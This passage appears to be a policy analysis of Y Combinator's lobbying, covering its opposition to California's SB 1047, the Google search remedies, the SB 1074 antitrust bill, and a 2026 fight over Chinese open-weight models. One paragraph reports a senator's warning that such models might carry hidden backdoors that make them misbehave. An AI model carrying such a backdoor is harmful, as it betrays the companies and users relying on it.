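Wiener says that Y Combinator was among the first organisations he asked for comments in 2023, before he introduced the bill. Y Combinator took no public position until June 21, 2024, a month after the state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. That day it sent two Assembly committee chairs a letter signed by more than 140 founders of AI startups. The founders wrote that the bill could "threaten the vibrancy of California's technology economy and undermine competition".

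Lowe told Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* that the "grassroots letter" had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours" and represented the voice of Little Tech in California. According to Bloomberg, Lowe also went through Y Combinator's list of companies and asked those that the bill might affect to contact the Assembly's judiciary committee. The founders may well have been sincere, but Y Combinator's organising made the campaign less spontaneous than his statement suggests. Lowe had earlier accused other groups of faking grassroots support for startups.

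Lowe's reported statements on SB 1047 are about the burden on startups and their right to a hearing, and none of them calls the bill regulatory capture. He came closest when he told Bloomberg that the largest companies, with their "very narrow self interest", had historically misrepresented Little Tech. That complaint is about who speaks for the industry, and it is compatible with Big Tech having opposed the bill.

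Others did make the capture argument. In a June 3 essay that did not name SB 1047, Tan warned lawmakers not to "cave to Big Tech lobbying and craft policy that closes off AI development". Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz said in an interview published by his firm that large companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" would shape the bill's definitions to suit themselves, and called it "blatant regulatory capture".

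### Wiener's reply

Wiener replied to both firms on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He addressed the founders' claims one by one and complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

Wiener was angriest about the founders' claim that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. The bill then required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not count. Brookings published an analysis that reached the same conclusion. a16z accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about the need for purposeful conduct, but objected that company officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk.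 That requirement might well have worried officers and raised their legal costs, but the founders' claim was still wrong.

On liability, the founders argued that the blame for misuse belonged to "those who abuse these tools", not to developers (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, 2024). Wiener pointed out that people harmed by an AI model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. He said his bill let only the attorney general sue, and only if a developer of a covered model had neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". That understated the bill's reach, because the attorney general could also act on an imminent threat to public safety. a16z replied that contracts often prevent software customers from suing for negligence. But the rule it cited concerns purely financial losses, and would not stop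 a stranger injured in an attack from suing.

The founders also feared that a required "kill switch", together with the safety tests, "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener said that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, and that he had recently amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". The worry had some basis in the earlier wording, since the committee's summary of the June text said that developers must be able to shut down "a covered model" and didn't mention control. The final bill confirmed Wiener's reading but left open how much care developers owed once other people had their weights.

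Some of the founders' other claims were much less plausible. They suggested that the bill might apply to Google's search algorithm, but Wiener answered that the bill's computing and cost thresholds excluded such software. They also said that the bill would not cover companies outside California. Wiener replied that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, but a16z noted that the text contained no such condition, and the final definition of a developer did not add one.

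### From the July event to the final vote

In late July, Lowe invited every AI founder who lived in Wiener's district to Y Combinator's San Francisco office. More than 100 founders came to criticise the bill at the event, where Khan also defended open-weight models. Lowe then wrote a memo on the discussion and had it widely distributed in Sacramento. He stressed that most of the founders were Wiener's constituents, "running AI startups directly impacted by the proposed legislation", although under the bill's thresholds hardly any of those startups can have been directly affected.

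Wiener also spoke at Y Combinator that month and said he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would have overseen developers. He removed it from the bill in August. He also replaced the criminal penalty for false statements with civil ones, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The bill's supporters wrote in their *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the text no longer named shutdown or deletion of a model as a remedy.

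These changes met several of the founders' objections, but Y Combinator was not solely responsible for them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had also asked Wiener to drop the division. The Assembly passed the amended bill 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate then approved it 29 to 9.

### Which companies took sides

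Most of the leading AI companies opposed SB 1047, which weakens the argument that the bill was their scheme. CalMatters (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among its opponents, alongside Y Combinator. This put Lowe, who had spent more than a decade fighting Google, on the same side as the company. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

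Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, supported the bill. Anthropic was more hesitant. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that such regulation was premature, and in July the company offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. After Wiener adopted several of its suggestions, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

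The blog Astral Codex Ten, which gave the supporters' account, said that the opposition of three of the biggest AI companies proved the capture theorists "exactly wrong". Their opposition is strong evidence against the claim that Big Tech was behind the bill. OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed, so they stood to gain most if Meta and others stopped publishing weights. They opposed the bill anyway, which suggests that they expected it to harm them more than any such advantage would help.

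Capture theorists' best answer is that a company can oppose a rule and still gain from it relative to smaller rivals. Air Street Press' *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, written by an investment firm that opposed the bill, says that large technology companies would have killed Europe's data protection law if they could, even though they may bear its costs more easily than challengers. The firm conceded that SB 1047 might also give Big Tech a relative advantage, but said that Big Tech "didn't actually lobby for it" and called regulatory capture a "loser argument". Capture can also come later, once companies help decide what counts as reasonable care. This is a sensible reason to watch how officials apply a law, but it concedes that capture does not explain where SB 1047 came from.

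Anthropic comes closest to being an exception, since it helped rewrite a bill that would have regulated it. But its best-known request, to abolish the new regulator, reduced state oversight and created no obstacle for startups. And if capture means putting private welfare ahead of the public's, companies can also achieve it by defeating a good rule. Anyone who believed that SB 1047 served the public could therefore have accused its opponents of capture.

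### Newsom's veto

At Lowe's urging, Tan wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on September 26 to ask for a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill three days later. Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He later worked with Y Combinator on a different bill.

Newsom (2024) objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He did not mention startups, open source or competition. Taken literally, his argument would support extending safety rules to the small developers that Y Combinator wanted to protect. He also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before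 acting.

Other parts of the message are closer to what the bill's opponents had said. Newsom complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Many investors and founders also wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Newsom called for a more adaptable approach, and Bloomberg noted that people at Lowe's event had criticised the bill as inflexible.

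Lowe told Bloomberg, "I like to think we had a big impact on that." The timing of Tan's letter and the overlap on flexibility fit his claim, but Newsom had plenty of other encouragement to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it, as did the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. When Newsom announced the veto, he chose Li to help lead a study of AI risks. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, listed Tan among the bill's influential opponents but gave more weight to Ron Conway, an investor and major Newsom donor. Newsom had also warned against overregulation in May, a month before Y Combinator took a public position.

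Lowe's campaign probably had its greatest effect by changing who appeared to oppose the bill. Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate who followed the fight, told Bloomberg that Big Tech often lobbies against bills, but that she had never seen the startup community join in. Lowe had organised the kind of small-company coalition he called for in 2020, which allowed Newsom to side with Google, Meta and OpenAI without seeming to act only for them.

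## From the Google remedies to open-weight models, 2025–2026

On May 9, 2025, Y Combinator filed a brief supporting the Justice Department in its search case against Google, and applied Lowe's old argument about Google to AI (Y Combinator, 2025). Judge Amit Mehta had ruled the previous August that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising, and he now had to choose remedies.

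### The search remedies

In its brief, Y Combinator describes AI as an "inflection point", a time when a new technology gives startups a chance against a dominant firm and gives that firm a reason to block or buy them. Microsoft, for example, blocked rival web browsers in the 1990s, and Facebook later bought startups that were growing on mobile phones. Y Combinator wanted to fund AI tools that answer questions or act for people online, and it expected Google to use its search monopoly to hold those tools back. Lowe had made a similar argument to the Senate about vertical search.

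Y Combinator backed all of the government's proposed remedies and singled out several that affected AI. It wanted Google to open its search index and user data to startups, with privacy safeguards. It asked the court to stop Google from using search to promote its own AI tools over rivals' and from signing exclusive deals for AI training data. It also wanted limits on Google's payments to the companies that distribute its search engine, since those agreements affected the channels used for half of American searches. Lowe had been unsure in 2020 how much training data mattered, but his employer now treated it as a "critical input".

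Some of the brief's evidence is about acquisitions, where critics most doubt investors' commitment to antitrust. It cites a paper by Sai Krishna Kamepalli and colleagues, who found that venture capital investment in a sector fell by 40% after Google or Facebook made a major acquisition there. If that is right, a sale that rewards one startup's investors can make it harder for the next startup in that sector to raise money. Y Combinator also praised the FTC for stopping Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, though an investor who only wanted easy sales to large companies would have had little reason to do so. Arm went public and was soon worth more than $100 billion.

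On September 2, 2025, Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered Google to share data and supply search results to competitors, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy*. *Google Must Share Data With AI Rivals* describes one part of the order, a one-time snapshot of the web addresses and pages that Google had collected. A competitor can get the snapshot by showing that it intends to compete with Google search, can maintain the data and poses no risk to national security. The snapshot could help a new search company get started, but it would soon go out of date because the web changes constantly.

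Mehta also restricted Google's contracts for search and AI apps, though Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) called the limits modest. He let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others.

AI was one of Mehta's reasons for restraint. He wrote that it might be a game changer in search, and that tens of millions of people already asked chatbots for information they once looked up on a search engine. Y Combinator saw the same change as a reason for stronger remedies. The disagreement depends on whether a new AI product can reach people without Google's help. Mehta's numbers show that the best-known chatbots can, but they are much weaker evidence that a startup few people have heard of could do the same.

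The judgment runs for six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*. Google appealed on January 16, 2026 and asked the court to put the ruling on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reported. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal on February 3. They want the appeals court to end the revenue sharing, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). That would bring the remedy closer to Y Combinator's request. The court had not scheduled a hearing when the government filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on October 21. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides had asked for a hearing to be held as early as December 9.

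### The American Innovators Network and SB 1074

A month before the brief, Y Combinator had joined Andreessen Horowitz in a new lobbying group, the American Innovators Network. Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) reported its launch on April 2, 2025. The other partners included the AI companies Anyscale and Sourcegraph. The group's executive director, Vanessa Day, had been a senior adviser to Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. The group described itself as the first organisation to focus solely on small technology startups. In his statement for the launch, Lowe referred to "six or so huge companies".

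That phrase fits Lowe's campaign against Google better than it fits the network's programme. In *America's Little Tech Imperative*, the network says that complex regulation makes it harder for startups to compete with larger, established companies. Under the heading "Break Down Barriers to Entry", it proposes simpler licensing, less duplicated oversight and easier government procurement. These proposals all address barriers that governments create, whereas Lowe's work at Yelp had focused on barriers that Google created.

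In March 2026, Y Combinator and Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group, co-sponsored a California bill with Scott Wiener, the state senator whose AI safety bill, SB 1047, Y Combinator had helped to defeat. The new bill was Senate Bill 1074, the BASED Act (Blocking Anticompetitive Self-preferencing by Entrenched Dominant platforms). California's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, covers agreements between companies but generally does not cover a company acting alone, so a business in Yelp's position can do little with it.

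According to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *SB 1074 (Wiener)* (2026), the bill covered platforms that had averaged at least 100 million monthly users in the United States over the previous 24 months and whose owners had an average market value of at least $1 trillion. The committee thought that probably only Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft met both thresholds.

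Those companies could not have favoured their own products in rankings, displays or default settings. They could not have used a seller's private data to develop a competing product, or used clauses that guarantee the platform the best terms to stop businesses from setting their own prices. They would also have had to let other companies' products work with the same operating systems, hardware and features as their own, and let users take their data elsewhere.

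One clause applied this to AI by barring platforms from designing an AI summary, chatbot or shopping assistant to systematically favour their own products or their commercial partners'. A platform could escape the ban by showing that it judged everyone's content by the same neutral method. The clause extended Lowe's complaint about Google's answer boxes to AI-generated answers. The bill also kept his "2+2" exception, so platforms could still display calculations, the time and other facts with a single correct answer, as long as this did not systematically displace a competitive market for the information.

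A company could defend its conduct by proving that the conduct was narrowly tailored and reasonably necessary for a purpose that helped competition, and that the benefits clearly outweighed the harm. This put the burden of proof on the platform, as Lowe had wanted in 2020. The state could sue, and anyone whose business or property the conduct had injured could sue for three times their losses.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 8–1, but it stalled on April 20 when the privacy committee split 3–3. According to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls*, the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill's standards were vague and could lead to costly lawsuits and higher prices. Apple compared the bill to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which it blamed for less innovation, a worse user experience and new privacy risks. Lowe had published a defence of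 the European law in July 2025.

The complaint about vagueness has some merit. The bill compared a platform's treatment of its own products with its treatment of "comparable" ones, but every ranking involves a judgment about what people want, and a court would have had to decide when that judgment was neutral. In 2013, the FTC declined to second-guess Google on much the same question. Apple's objection is harder to assess, since the company loses money when rivals can bypass its app store. But Shane Gill, a supporter of the bill and co-founder of AltStore, said in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *The BASED Act Sparks Broad Support From Tech Leaders* that his company's alternative app store for Apple devices exists only because the European law required Apple to allow it. His account is good evidence that such a law can let in a competitor, though it doesn't show how the law affects privacy.

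The two sides had swapped arguments since 2024. That year, founders organised by Y Combinator had warned that SB 1047 would burden startups and damage competition, and Wiener had answered that it covered only the largest models. In the debate over SB 1074, Big Tech's allies warned of vague rules and lawsuits, while the investor Kim-Mai Cutler praised the bill for "tightly scoping obligations to only the very largest platforms". Y Combinator could consistently support SB 1074 and oppose SB 1047 if it mainly cared about who would bear the burden and whether the rule opened a market. Its positions would be harder to reconcile if it had opposed SB 1047 because it objected to uncertain legal duties in general.

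Until 2030 the size test counted only market capitalisation, so the bill would have exempted privately held companies, whatever their valuation. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the committee voted. If their assistants became the main way people find products, the companies could have favoured their own products for several years unless they went public and met the other tests. The exemption was a cautious way to avoid regulating young companies, but it might also have protected the next gatekeepers while they established themselves.

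Tan and Yelp's chief executive, Jeremy Stoppelman, endorsed the bill. Tan said it was "not about punishing success". After the vote, Wiener planned to revive the bill. AB 1776, another California bill to expand state antitrust law, was still moving through the legislature.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

By July 2026 Y Combinator was also trying to prevent a ban on Chinese AI models. The Chinese company Moonshot had released an open-weight model, Kimi K3, which outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Reports then suggested that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models.

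On July 22, nearly 200 companies appealed to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials through a new group, the Little Tech Association. They wanted the United States to develop its own leading open-weight models and keep access to those "already available worldwide", according to an extract in HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The group's executive director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", meaning safeguards against particular risks.

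Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reported that the association's founding members and largest funders were Y Combinator, Replit, Proton and Yelp. Yelp's membership connects the association to Lowe's old campaign. Y Combinator still listed Lowe as its head of public policy in May 2026, but Godfrey spoke publicly for the association, and Tan had that role for Y Combinator on SB 1074.

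The Little Tech Association's description of itself in Silicon Florist's *Tired of Big Tech holding all of the power* combines two aims that Y Combinator had often pursued with different partners. The association wants rules that do not crush small teams with "compliance costs built for giants", and open systems in which no gatekeeper decides who gets a chance. On August 3 it supported Adam Candeub's nomination to run the Justice Department's antitrust division. Its *Nomination of D. Adam Candeub* (2026) praises his work on how a dominant search engine can steer people towards its own services, and argues that enforcers who look only at prices will miss "degraded quality", a point Lowe had made about Google search.

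A YouGov survey of 1,275 adults, also commissioned by the association, found that 71% thought large technology companies and their chief executives had too much power, and 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against them. Fewer than one in five trusted Big Tech to manage AI, but nearly half trusted no institution to do so, even though small businesses were among the choices. The results show public support for antitrust enforcement, but they do not show that Americans want Chinese models to remain available.

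There was a serious security case for restrictions. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, warned in a letter that Chinese open-weight models might contain backdoors, hidden ways to make a model misbehave, and that audits offered only limited assurance. He also feared that American companies would come to depend on Chinese models. The Pentagon already barred its agencies and contractors from using models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

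Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, training its own model on Fable's outputs. He also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia servers that the United States bans it from having. Moonshot had not responded.

The startups replied that a ban would not stop the models from spreading. This is a good answer to fears of criminal misuse, because people outside the United States could still download the weights and Americans could probably find copies. It does not answer Cotton's concern about backdoors, because keeping a model out of an American company's software would also keep out any backdoor it contained, even if the rest of the world kept using it. But that danger is greatest in sensitive systems, which the government could protect with narrower limits such as the Pentagon's. If Kratsios was right about Moonshot, the government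 could also punish that company without banning every Chinese model.

The letter's effect is unclear. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban.

### The statement with Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI

Two days after the startups' letter, Y Combinator joined some of the largest companies in the industry in signing a statement defending open weights. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) that 32 companies and organisations signed it on July 24, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) later grew to more than 250 names, including Google, Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network. Of the five companies that SB 1074 would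 probably have covered, only Apple was not on the list.

The signatories argued that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for every task. They said this would increase competition in chips, cloud computing and applications as well as in models. They accepted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

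The statement did not address limits on Chinese models, the question that worried the startups most. According to Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), the signatories presented open weights as a way to keep the United States ahead. They did not mention China or Moonshot, so a company could sign the statement and still want limits on Chinese models. The statement defended distillation as a normal technique but left room for action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

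The coalition is easier to understand from what each company sells. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, so they can earn money when a customer runs somebody else's open model. Cotton wrote in his letter that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek as an alternative for one of its products. Startups get a cheaper model to build on, so they share an interest with the cloud companies, even though they may later need protection from those companies. This explanation works less well for OpenAI, which depends heavily on selling access to closed models.

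### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

The dispute led to a new version of the capture argument, aimed at the leading AI developers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models, citing security. Suhail Doshi, who founded the startup Particle and belongs to the Little Tech Association, said a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies. "It's great for Anthropic", he added, because the survivors would have to buy its models.

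This claim about who would gain is stronger than the argument against SB 1047. That bill could have hurt most startups only indirectly, by leading developers to publish fewer models. A ban would take a cheap competitor off the American market, and some of its customers would have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI instead. Doshi's prediction still looks exaggerated, because startups could switch to American open-weight models. However, the association's call for "world-leading" ones suggests that it did not think the existing models were good enough.

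The evidence about motives is weaker. Anthropic did not sign the July 24 statement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the statement's safety claims. In Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), he said he did not agree that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely". That view favours his company's business, but it is also a reasonable position on an unsettled question. Khan, who had no closed model to sell, had warned about the misuse of open models in 2024. If Kratsios's allegation is true, Anthropic also has a legitimate grievance against Moonshot.

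OpenAI's position is harder to determine because it had reportedly pushed for curbs and then signed a statement against "premature restrictions on open models". The two positions are compatible if the company wanted limits only on Chinese models. Fortune's commentator suspected that commercial interests lay behind the public arguments on every side. That suspicion should extend to Y Combinator, whose companies would pay more for AI after a ban.

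Political donations also complicate the idea that AI companies want regulation to protect them. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group that supported SB 1074, asked politicians to disavow Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums for independent political spending. Tech Oversight said the super PAC had received more than $50 million from donors including leaders of OpenAI, and that it supported a federal law to override state AI laws. Those donors were helping to fight state regulation, including the kind of safety rule that capture theorists had accused large developers of wanting.

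Stigler's theory could explain why a company would resist state AI laws while favouring curbs on Chinese models. A company that wants to use government for its own benefit has reason to oppose rules that cost it money and support those that keep competitors out. But the company could also sincerely believe that states regulate AI badly and that Chinese models are dangerous. The donations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.
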